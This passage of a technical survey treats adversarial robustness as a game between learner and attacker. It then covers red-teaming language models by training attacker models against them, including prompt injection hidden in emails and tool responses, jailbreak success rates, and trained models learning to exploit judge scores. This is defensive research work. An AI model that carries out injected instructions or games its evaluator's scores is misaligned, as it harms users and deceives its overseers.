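| Learns about the model by querying it | A procedure replaces the coupling | The problem may no longer split |
| Sees which model the learner drew | Separate attack on each model | Lotteries no longer help |
| Tries again after a failure | One success is enough | A lottery can be worse than every model in it |
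| Pursues its own aims | Two different payoffs | Minimax theorems apply only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one |

### What the attacker may change

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers into five groups by the inputs they may use. Attackers in two of the groups start from an example drawn from the data and may alter it either too slightly for anyone to notice or in any way that preserves its content. For instance, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers only want to see the fight. Attackers in the other three groups make their own inputs. In one group the inputs must look genuine, in another they must carry some content, such as the advertisement in a spam email, and in the last they can be anything.

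An attacker that starts from the data is a pinned attacker. Let T(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, and let the attack cost be 0 inside T(x) and infinite outside it. For rotations, T(x) might contain x turned by up to 30 degrees. For patches, it contains every image that differs from x only inside one small square. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) similarly defines permitted changes using a threat function that can vary by input.

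The payoff is still linear in the coupling π, and the permitted set T(x) does not have to be convex. If a mixed strategy chooses equally between two images with patches in different corners, it uses each image half of the time and never their average, which shows traces of both patches and is not permitted. The proof that the duality gap is zero still works if a limit of permitted changes is itself permitted and no example can move arbitrarily far. The lower bound for a sample with two classes also holds if we mark a pair of examples when their permitted sets overlap, instead of when they are at most 2ε apart.

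An attacker that makes its own inputs isn't limited to a fixed distribution, but it usually shares the system with ordinary users, whose inputs still come from one. A spam filter, for example, has to handle both spam and ordinary email.

### Costs that examples share

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) lists costs that an attacker pays before altering any example, such as studying the target, stealing or imitating the model, and buying hardware. Suppose these costs equal the reward from 100 successful attacks. An attacker that could fool the model on only 80 examples should not attack, but one that could fool it on 200 should. Whether to attack one example therefore depends on how many others the attacker could also exploit.

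A setup cost also makes the attacker's payoff non-concave in π, because attacking half of the examples costs as much to set up as attacking all of them. Letting the attacker randomize between whole plans makes the payoff linear again, but the attacker's strategy is then a measure over couplings. Samsinger and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the attacker pays the setup cost whether or not it attacks.

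Researchers rarely measure how much money and human work an attack takes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. Researchers usually count queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first.

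### Attackers that have to ask

An attacker that cannot inspect the model may still be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Its strategy is then a procedure that chooses each input based on the earlier answers.

The three-point game shows why such a problem may not split into a separate problem for each example. Suppose the learner tosses a coin once and keeps f₁ or f₂ for good. The attacker has two negative examples at 0. Pushing an example left fools f₁, and pushing it right fools f₂. If the attacker treats each example separately, it succeeds half the time. But if it pushes the first example left and sees the classifier's answer, it learns which classifier it faces and can fool that classifier on the second example with certainty. Its average success rate is then 3/4, and with n examples it is 1 − 1/(2n).

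If there are finitely many possible inputs and queries, the attacker has finitely many procedures, and the game still has a mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium can be hard to find because there are so many procedures. With only ten possible inputs, five queries and yes-or-no answers, the attacker already has 10³¹ of them.

### Attackers that see the drawn model

The benefit of a lottery depends on hiding the draw. In the definition of adversarial risk that Meunier and colleagues use for a lottery ν, the attacker has to choose one altered input x′ for all the models at once:

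R(ν) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ sup over x′ of ∫ ℓ(θ, (x′, y)) dν(θ) ].

Now suppose the attacker sees the drawn θ before choosing x′. It can then use a different x′ for each model, so the supremum moves inside the integral. The risk becomes

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ ∫ sup over x′ of ℓ(θ, (x′, y)) dν(θ) ] = ∫ R(θ) dν(θ) ≥ inf over θ of R(θ).

The equality holds because, for a bounded loss, we may average over examples and models in either order. The lottery's risk is then the average of its models' adversarial risks. An average cannot be below its smallest term, so at least one model is as good as the lottery. The proof works for any number of classes and any attack set. It also covers a penalty on each alteration, which we subtract inside the supremum.

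An attacker might learn the draw by running the model on its own device or by predicting the learner's random numbers. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. They accept a fresh random draw for each input as such a secret, provided that the attacker knows the distribution. A single draw reused for every input is a worse secret, because the attacker can infer it from the model's answers.

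Drawing a fresh model for each query has a different weakness, because the attacker can submit the same input again. An alteration that succeeds with probability 0.2 on each try succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability 0.89. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly for this reason. With unlimited tries, the attacker eventually succeeds on every example where it can fool at least one model in the lottery.

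Suppose the learner draws one of two networks with equal probability. On 30% of examples, a single alteration fools both networks. On another 20%, the attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same alteration. On another 5%, the attacker can fool only the first network, and on another 5%, only the second.

| Attacker | Risk of the lottery | Risk of either network alone |
|---|---|---|
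| One try, does not see the draw | 45% | 55% |
| One try, sees the draw | 55% | 55% |
| Unlimited tries, fresh draw each time | 60% | 55% |

A learner can protect a lottery by limiting how many times an attacker can try. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban a user at the first upload of forbidden pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a system of several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the deep networks at the bottom see few events. The game describes only one model, but a real attacker has to get past every layer.

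### Attackers with their own aims

A zero-sum game can still model some attackers with unusual aims. In malware detection, for example, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious program as harmless. If both players count only that error, the loss function changes but the game is still zero-sum.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study two players whose payoffs do not cancel out. The attacker chooses a behaviour v, earns R(v), and loses K if the learner flags it. It keeps R(v) even then, just as the maker of a malicious app keeps what the app earned before its removal. Let q(v) be the probability that the learner flags v, p the probability that a user is an attacker, N(v) the share of honest users who behave like v, and L the cost of a false alarm. The payoffs are

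attacker: R(v) − Kq(v)

learner: −[R(v) − Kq(v)] − ((1 − p)/p) · L · Σ N(v′)q(v′).

The learner's and attacker's payoffs do not add up to zero, because false alarms lower the learner's payoff without raising the attacker's. But the attacker cannot influence the false-alarm term, so adding the learner's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff does not change the attacker's preferences. With this addition, and the learner's payoff unchanged, the game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria.

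For example, suppose a malicious app can earn 1, 2 or 3, with K = 4, L = 2 and p = 0.2. Of the honest apps, 70% look like an attack that earns 1, 20% like one that earns 2, and 10% like one that earns 3.

| Reward | Honest apps | Attacker's probability | Learner flags with probability | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 1/2 | 1 |

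The attacker is indifferent among the three rewards. It uses 2 and 3 in the same proportion as honest apps do, which leaves the learner indifferent about flagging them. A fixed rule would not be an equilibrium. If the learner always flagged 2 and 3, the attacker would always choose 1, and all of the learner's flags would be false alarms.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the learner needs to randomize only over thresholds on the attacker's reward. Here, it flags anything with a reward of 2 or more with probability 1/4, only rewards of 3 with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise. Randomizing helps here, as in the game with penalized attacks, because an attacker has to give up some of its reward to avoid detection.

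The model does not fit spam, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. It also assumes that the learner knows the attacker's payoff. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) removes both restrictions. It lets the attacker's gains with and without detection depend on v in any way, and it allows several types of attacker, with the learner knowing only how likely each type is. As before, adding the false-alarm term makes the game zero-sum, so the learner's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best guarantee against the worst attack.

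To describe this strategy, we need only one number for each type, the most that type can gain. Suppose a fraudster gains the amount v of a payment if the bank misses it and nothing if the bank flags it. To keep the expected gain at or below G, the bank has to flag a payment of v with probability at least 1 − G/v. For G = 100, it flags half of all payments of 200 and 90% of payments of 1,000. With several types, the bank flags each payment with the highest probability that any type requires. Lowering G reduces fraud but causes more false alarms.

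This method works because adding a term that depends only on the opponent's choice does not change a player's preferences. The harm an attack does to the learner can therefore also differ from the attacker's reward, as Dritsoula and colleagues point out, since the learner does not choose v. But this holds only if the players move simultaneously. A learner that commits first can influence v, and would want to steer the attacker towards attacks that reward the attacker well but do the learner little harm. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label while the learner minds every error, there may be no such term, and an equilibrium may not be the learner's best choice, as in the earlier game where the attacker maximized cross-entropy.

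Some people alter their data to get a favourable decision, whether or not it is correct, rather than to cause an error. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies this case and gives conditions under which a randomised classifier has a strictly lower risk than the best single classifier.

### When a defence is worth its price

Adversarial risk assumes that the attacker gets to alter every input. If it alters only a share ρ, a robust network may not be worth its lower accuracy on clean data. Let Δacc be the clean accuracy the learner gives up by using the robust network, and Δrob the accuracy under attack that it gains. If all errors cost the same, the robust network is better when

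ρ > Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob).

Samsinger and colleagues put this threshold at about 17% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. Better defences have lowered it. It is 7.3% for the most robust network in Bunzel's survey and the best ordinary one, if the ordinary network always fails under attack.

Samsinger and colleagues suggest that a realistic share of attacked inputs may be as low as 1%. At that share, the ordinary network would be right on 98.5% of all inputs and the robust one on 93.4%. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the comparison reverses, because the share of attacked inputs above which the robust network is better drops below 0.1%.

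The attacker may also have no reason to attack. Suppose it breaks even at a success rate of 40%. Its success rate is 100% against the ordinary network and 24.7% against the robust one. If the learner always used the robust network, the attacker would stop, and the learner would then prefer the ordinary network. In equilibrium, the learner uses the ordinary network about 20% of the time, which makes the overall success rate exactly 40%, and the attacker alters 7.3% of all inputs. But Samsinger and colleagues expect the break-even rate to be close to zero in practice, because attacks are cheap and mostly go unpunished. The attacker then alters every input it can, and the learner's choice depends on how many inputs the attacker can alter.

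### What attacks reveal about the attacker

A learner that does not know its attacker can try to infer the threat model from past attacks. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by three things: the model it believes it faces, the changes it can make and its objective. The paper proves that for a linear model, one observed attack cannot identify all three, because whatever we assume about two of them, some version of the third makes the attack optimal. For example, a loan applicant who alters their stated income but not their address may believe that the model ignores addresses, or may find a false address hard to document.

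The method searches for an attacker whose best attacks match the observed ones. For linear models, it often reproduced the attacks almost perfectly with parameters far from the true ones. Attacks on quadratic models reveal more about the attacker, because the best attack varies from input to input. On artificial data, the method recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective almost exactly. It recovered the attacker's beliefs about the model only partly, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped.

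A partly wrong description of the attacker may be good enough for defence. Training against the inferred attacker gave the learner roughly 90% to 100% of the improvement it would have gained from knowing the true one. On one set of handwritten digits the figure was at least 95%, although the inferred beliefs were hardly closer to the truth than the initial guess, plausibly because training uses only the attacks and not the reasons for them. But the available improvements were small, and the experiments assume that the learner knows the mathematical form of the attacker's problem. A real attacker may not fit that form and may change its methods once the learner adapts.

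### The case against small budgets

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example. Many papers mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool self-driving cars, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead. A small budget is also a poor model of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, but it can change many pixel values by far more than the budget allows.

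An attacker may succeed without altering any input, by submitting ordinary ones until the model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It takes about 8 tries on average against the robust network of Mądry and colleagues and 21 against their ordinary network, which makes fewer errors on clean pictures.

Robustness to small changes may also not carry over to larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its budget. When they altered only the background and left the digits readable, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line at random across the image also fooled it, with a median of six queries.

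Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined phishing pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector was uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks that are decades old. They admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients, and the database would probably miss attacks that nobody noticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion, where attackers cannot see the model's gradients and the features constrain one another.

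Even so, an attacker can search for bad inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. Gradients make the search faster, but the game models only what the attacker finds.

Proofs about small budgets can also give false confidence. A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same within some distance r of an input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that it does not show whether the answer is right or whether someone has already altered the input. A model that gives every input the same label would be certified at every input. The usual certificates also rarely cover rotations or shifts, and an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search.

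A certificate is still informative if the assumed attack budget is correct. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε and submits an input whose certified radius r is greater than ε. The clean input then lies within that radius, so the attack has not changed the answer. This conclusion no longer follows if the attacker can do more than the budget allows.

### The case for small budgets

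Carlini and colleagues agree that small budgets do not match real threats well, but they argue that a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail under a realistic threat model too. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, likewise calls this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. If the realistic attack set contains every change within the small budget, the realistic adversarial risk is at least as high as the risk measured under that budget, because a supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller.

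The condition matters because an attacker who can rewrite a program may still be unable to set each of the detector's features separately. Some feature changes within the budget may then correspond to no working program, so a detector that fails the test could still be safe in practice. The condition is much easier to meet for images when the attacker can edit them pixel by pixel.

A budget also gives researchers a precisely defined attack set, which they can calculate with and which the theorems about equilibria need. "Every change that preserves the content" does not define such a set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that nobody can formalize what it means for two inputs to have the same meaning, and that robustness within a budget is the foundation for other kinds of robustness.

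## Language models trained against an attacking model

Text has no obvious counterpart to a budget of 8 steps per pixel value. To make language models robust, researchers therefore often train one model to write difficult prompts and another to answer them. A judge, usually a third model, decides which model won. The answering model is the learner, and it should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, however the attacker words them.

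### The payoff

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, so its policy is a probability distribution over texts. Let a(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, b(y | x) the probability that the learner answers it with y, and r(x, y) the judge's score, which the learner tries to raise. The expected payoff is

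Σₓ a(x) Σᵧ b(y | x) r(x, y).

Suppose each player has several fixed models and draws one at the start of each conversation. If the learner draws model i with probability νᵢ, the attacker draws model j with probability qⱼ, and Fᵢⱼ is their average score, the payoff is Σ νᵢqⱼFᵢⱼ, which is linear in each player's mixture. Each player has to keep the same model for the whole conversation. If the learner drew again before its second reply, model i would write both replies with probability νᵢ², and the payoff would no longer be linear in the learner's mixture.

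In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), Ma, Yang and colleagues build such mixtures from populations of models on both sides. They solve the game between the populations and look for policies that reduce how much the opponent can gain. They state that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium.

Most later studies train a single network per player, and the payoff is not linear in a network's weights. Suppose a learner has one weight w and refuses a harmful prompt with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 50% for w = 0 and 98% for w = 4. Picking one of these two models at random, with equal probability, gives a refusal rate of 74%, but a single model with the average weight, 2, refuses 88% of the time. If the length of texts is limited, the game has finitely many pure strategies and therefore a mixed equilibrium, but gradient steps on the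 weights are not guaranteed to find it.

### What restrains the attacker

| Restraint | Closest counterpart | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of seed requests | Pinned marginal | The attacker sends only harmful prompts, and the learner refuses everything |
| Check that the prompt keeps the seed's intent | Attack cost | The attacker ignores the seed |
| Only one place open to editing | Attack set | The attacker changes things that a real one could not reach |
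| Penalty for straying from a reference model | Entropy penalty | The prompts become unreadable |
| Demand for variety | Ban on point masses | The attacker repeats one kind of prompt |

Self-RedTeam, the method of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, starts from 26,000 seed requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the learner gets the rest unaltered. As with a pinned marginal, the seeds restrict the attacker only if it is penalized for changing them. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker when its rewrite keeps the seed's class, harmful or harmless. This reward preserves the shares of the two classes, but the attacker can still replace one harmful topic with another.

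AdvGame, the method of *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, has a stricter check than Self-RedTeam. A judge decides whether each prompt keeps the seed's meaning, and a prompt that fails can never win a comparison, which amounts to an infinite attack cost. Self-RedTeam gives faithful prompts a finite reward, which can be worth giving up for a more effective unfaithful prompt.

Both methods also penalize the attacker by β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its policy from a reference model, the network before training. If the attacker always answers a seed with the same prompt, and the reference model would write that prompt once in a million times, the penalty is about 1.4 at AdvGame's β of 0.1 and 0.14 at Self-RedTeam's 0.01. Choosing evenly among ten prompts, each just as rare, lowers the penalty by β log 10, or 0.23 at AdvGame's β. The penalty for a prompt therefore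 depends on how often the attacker uses it, whereas an attack cost is fixed for each move.

The penalty keeps the attacker close to readable language, which limits the attacks the learner trains against. The PAIR attack writes readable prompts, while GCG searches for effective token strings, which are often meaningless. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, AdvGame reduced PAIR's success rate from 45.0% to 7.2%, but GCG's only from 61.6% to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%.

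It is hard to get varied prompts from an attacker trained against a fixed learner, because one best prompt per seed is enough and only the penalty favours more. In Self-RedTeam, 86.3% of such an attacker's prompts used the same tactic. When the learner trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Training a single learner alongside the attacker may still not give enough variety. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that an attacker trained with one learner often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many learners with different weaknesses. Ma and colleagues include a measure of diversity in the game itself.

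### Changing the embeddings instead

Other researchers have returned to small continuous changes. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker alter these numbers directly, which takes far less computation than searching for words. The attacker follows a gradient, as it does with images, and no second language model has to write prompts. If the changes stay within a fixed distance, the attacker is again pinned, with a per-example budget.

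But an altered embedding generally matches no real token, as *MixAT* (2025) points out. Robustness to altered embeddings carries over to altered text only if the permitted changes cover the text attacks that matter, and rewording a whole request may move its embeddings a long way. MixAT therefore adds some text attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding them improves on training with embedding attacks alone, at a similar running time.

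### What the equilibrium theorems prove

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam states that the learner's response to every prompt is safe at an equilibrium. It assumes that the judge gives −1 to an unsafe response and at least 0 to a safe one, and that a refusal is always safe. If the learner answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the learner's score at −1. The learner could then score at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be an equilibrium.

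This argument treats the response to each prompt as fixed. If the learner randomizes, a prompt whose responses score 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise has an average score of 0.8. If the attacker has better prompts to send, the learner loses nothing by leaving this flaw uncorrected. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the learner responds optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe response, an optimal learner never gives an unsafe one.

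That proof does not depend on the attacker, because a learner that maximizes the judge's score on every prompt is safe by the judge's standard no matter who writes the prompts. The difficulty is training such a learner. Wen and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. Self-RedTeam's theorem also describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one.

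In AdvGame, the penalties on both players give a unique equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every text separately, which a network with shared weights cannot do. The learner's best policy is proportional to b₀(y | x) exp(R/β), where b₀ is its reference model and R is its reward. This policy still gives some probability to any unsafe response that the reference model might give. If the reference model has two equally likely responses, one safe and one unsafe, and the safe one's reward is higher by 1, the policy gives the unsafe one a probability of 27% for β = 1 and 0.005% for β = 0.1.

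The uniqueness proof also allows the learner's best response to depend on the seed, but a real learner sees only the prompt. If the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a harmless one into the same ambiguous prompt, no response suits both, as with the cats and dogs that met at 0.5. The best response then depends on how often the attacker produces that prompt from each seed, but the proof assumes it doesn't depend on the attacker.

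Self-RedTeam departs from the theory in another way by using one network for both roles, so an update to the attacker also changes the learner. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) does the same. Wen and colleagues object that the two roles pull the weights in opposite directions, and AdvGame's developers object that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. Both teams train a separate network for each role.

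### Why the two models may get different rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. A nonsensical answer to a harmful request is neither a good refusal nor helpful, so an attacker can win by confusing the learner without getting it to do harm. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the learner answers a harmful seed prompt helpfully or refuses a harmless one.

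Wallace and colleagues also usually reward the attacker and the assistant separately. They mainly study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI assistant reads, such as an email. The attacker is rewarded if the assistant carries out the hidden instructions, and the assistant is rewarded if it resists them and finishes the user's task. If it resists but fails at the task, neither is rewarded.

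As with the margin attack on classifiers, when the players' rewards no longer sum to zero, an equilibrium is not guaranteed to give the learner its best worst case. AdvGame no longer trains the learner against an attacker optimized only to produce nonsense. It is also unclear how much the change of reward helps, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its separate networks, its judge and its training algorithm.

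### Results of training

Three studies tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, two collections that include deceptively worded harmful requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered. The first two rows come from the Self-RedTeam study, the next three from the AdvGame study, and the last three from Wen and colleagues.

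| Judge in the test | Model | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Original | 27.8% | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| WildGuard | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Original | 36.3% | 70.1% | 99.2% |
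| Qwen3Guard | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 44.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | MAGIC | 5.5% | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The original model's failure rate on HarmBench ranges from 27.8% to 36.3%, so only rows with the same judge are comparable. MAGIC's figures may also be too favorable, because Qwen3Guard was its judge in both training and evaluation.

Attacks that adapt to the trained model are a harder test. MAGIC reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3%, as judged by GPT-4o. In multi-turn conversations, where an attack counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, AdvGame reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Its developers attribute this drop to a weaker attacker, which wrote too few convincing harmless prompts for the learner to train on.

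The evidence that the attacker should keep learning is mixed. In AdvGame, the failure rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5% with a learning attacker and 16.6% with a fixed one. In MAGIC, a learning attacker led to a higher failure rate (19.8% instead of 12.7%), but the learner answered more harmless requests (96.8% instead of 91.6%) and was better at following ordinary instructions.

The largest experiment is OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red could edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it received no reward for an invalid attack. It could test attacks on the learner before submitting one. The researchers then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked that model in scenarios based on a public prompt-injection contest, fewer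 than 4% of attempts succeeded. The share of attacks resisted, among those that imitate the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

These models differ in many ways besides their training against GPT-Red, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that training. A smaller controlled experiment provides more direct evidence, because learners trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against fixed attackers. GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on kinds of task left out of its training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. A low success rate for GPT-Red does not limit how well other attackers could do, just as the value of a table of attacks on classifiers held only for the attacks in the table.

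### When the judge is wrong

All these games use the judge's score in place of actual harm. If that score is never off by more than δ, a learner that plays an equilibrium of the judged zero-sum game has a true worst-case score within 2δ of the best possible. High average accuracy is not enough for this guarantee, because both players search for texts that the judge gets wrong. The attacker gains when the judge marks a harmless response as harmful, and the learner gains when the judge marks a harmful response as safe.

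Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the learner was not allowed to use Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Training on such wins teaches the learner to avoid harmless behaviour.

How the judge evaluates responses also matters. AdvGame's judge compares two responses and picks the better one. When the developers had it score each response separately, both players' rewards looked better, but the failure rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The developers suspect that the models had learned to exploit the scores.

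Judge errors also distort tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. They would look better on a sample of all responses, because this one contains only responses that another judge had marked as harmful. But these responses determine an attack's reported success rate, and people judged many of them harmless.

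Repeated attempts make a judge's errors a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting at least one response flagged, even against a learner that never responds harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack using many random variations of a prompt benefited disproportionately from such errors.

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training is a partial safeguard. Self-RedTeam's developers trained one version with Qwen3Guard as the judge and tested it with WildGuard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. This is evidence that the model didn't merely learn to exploit one judge, but the test can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.
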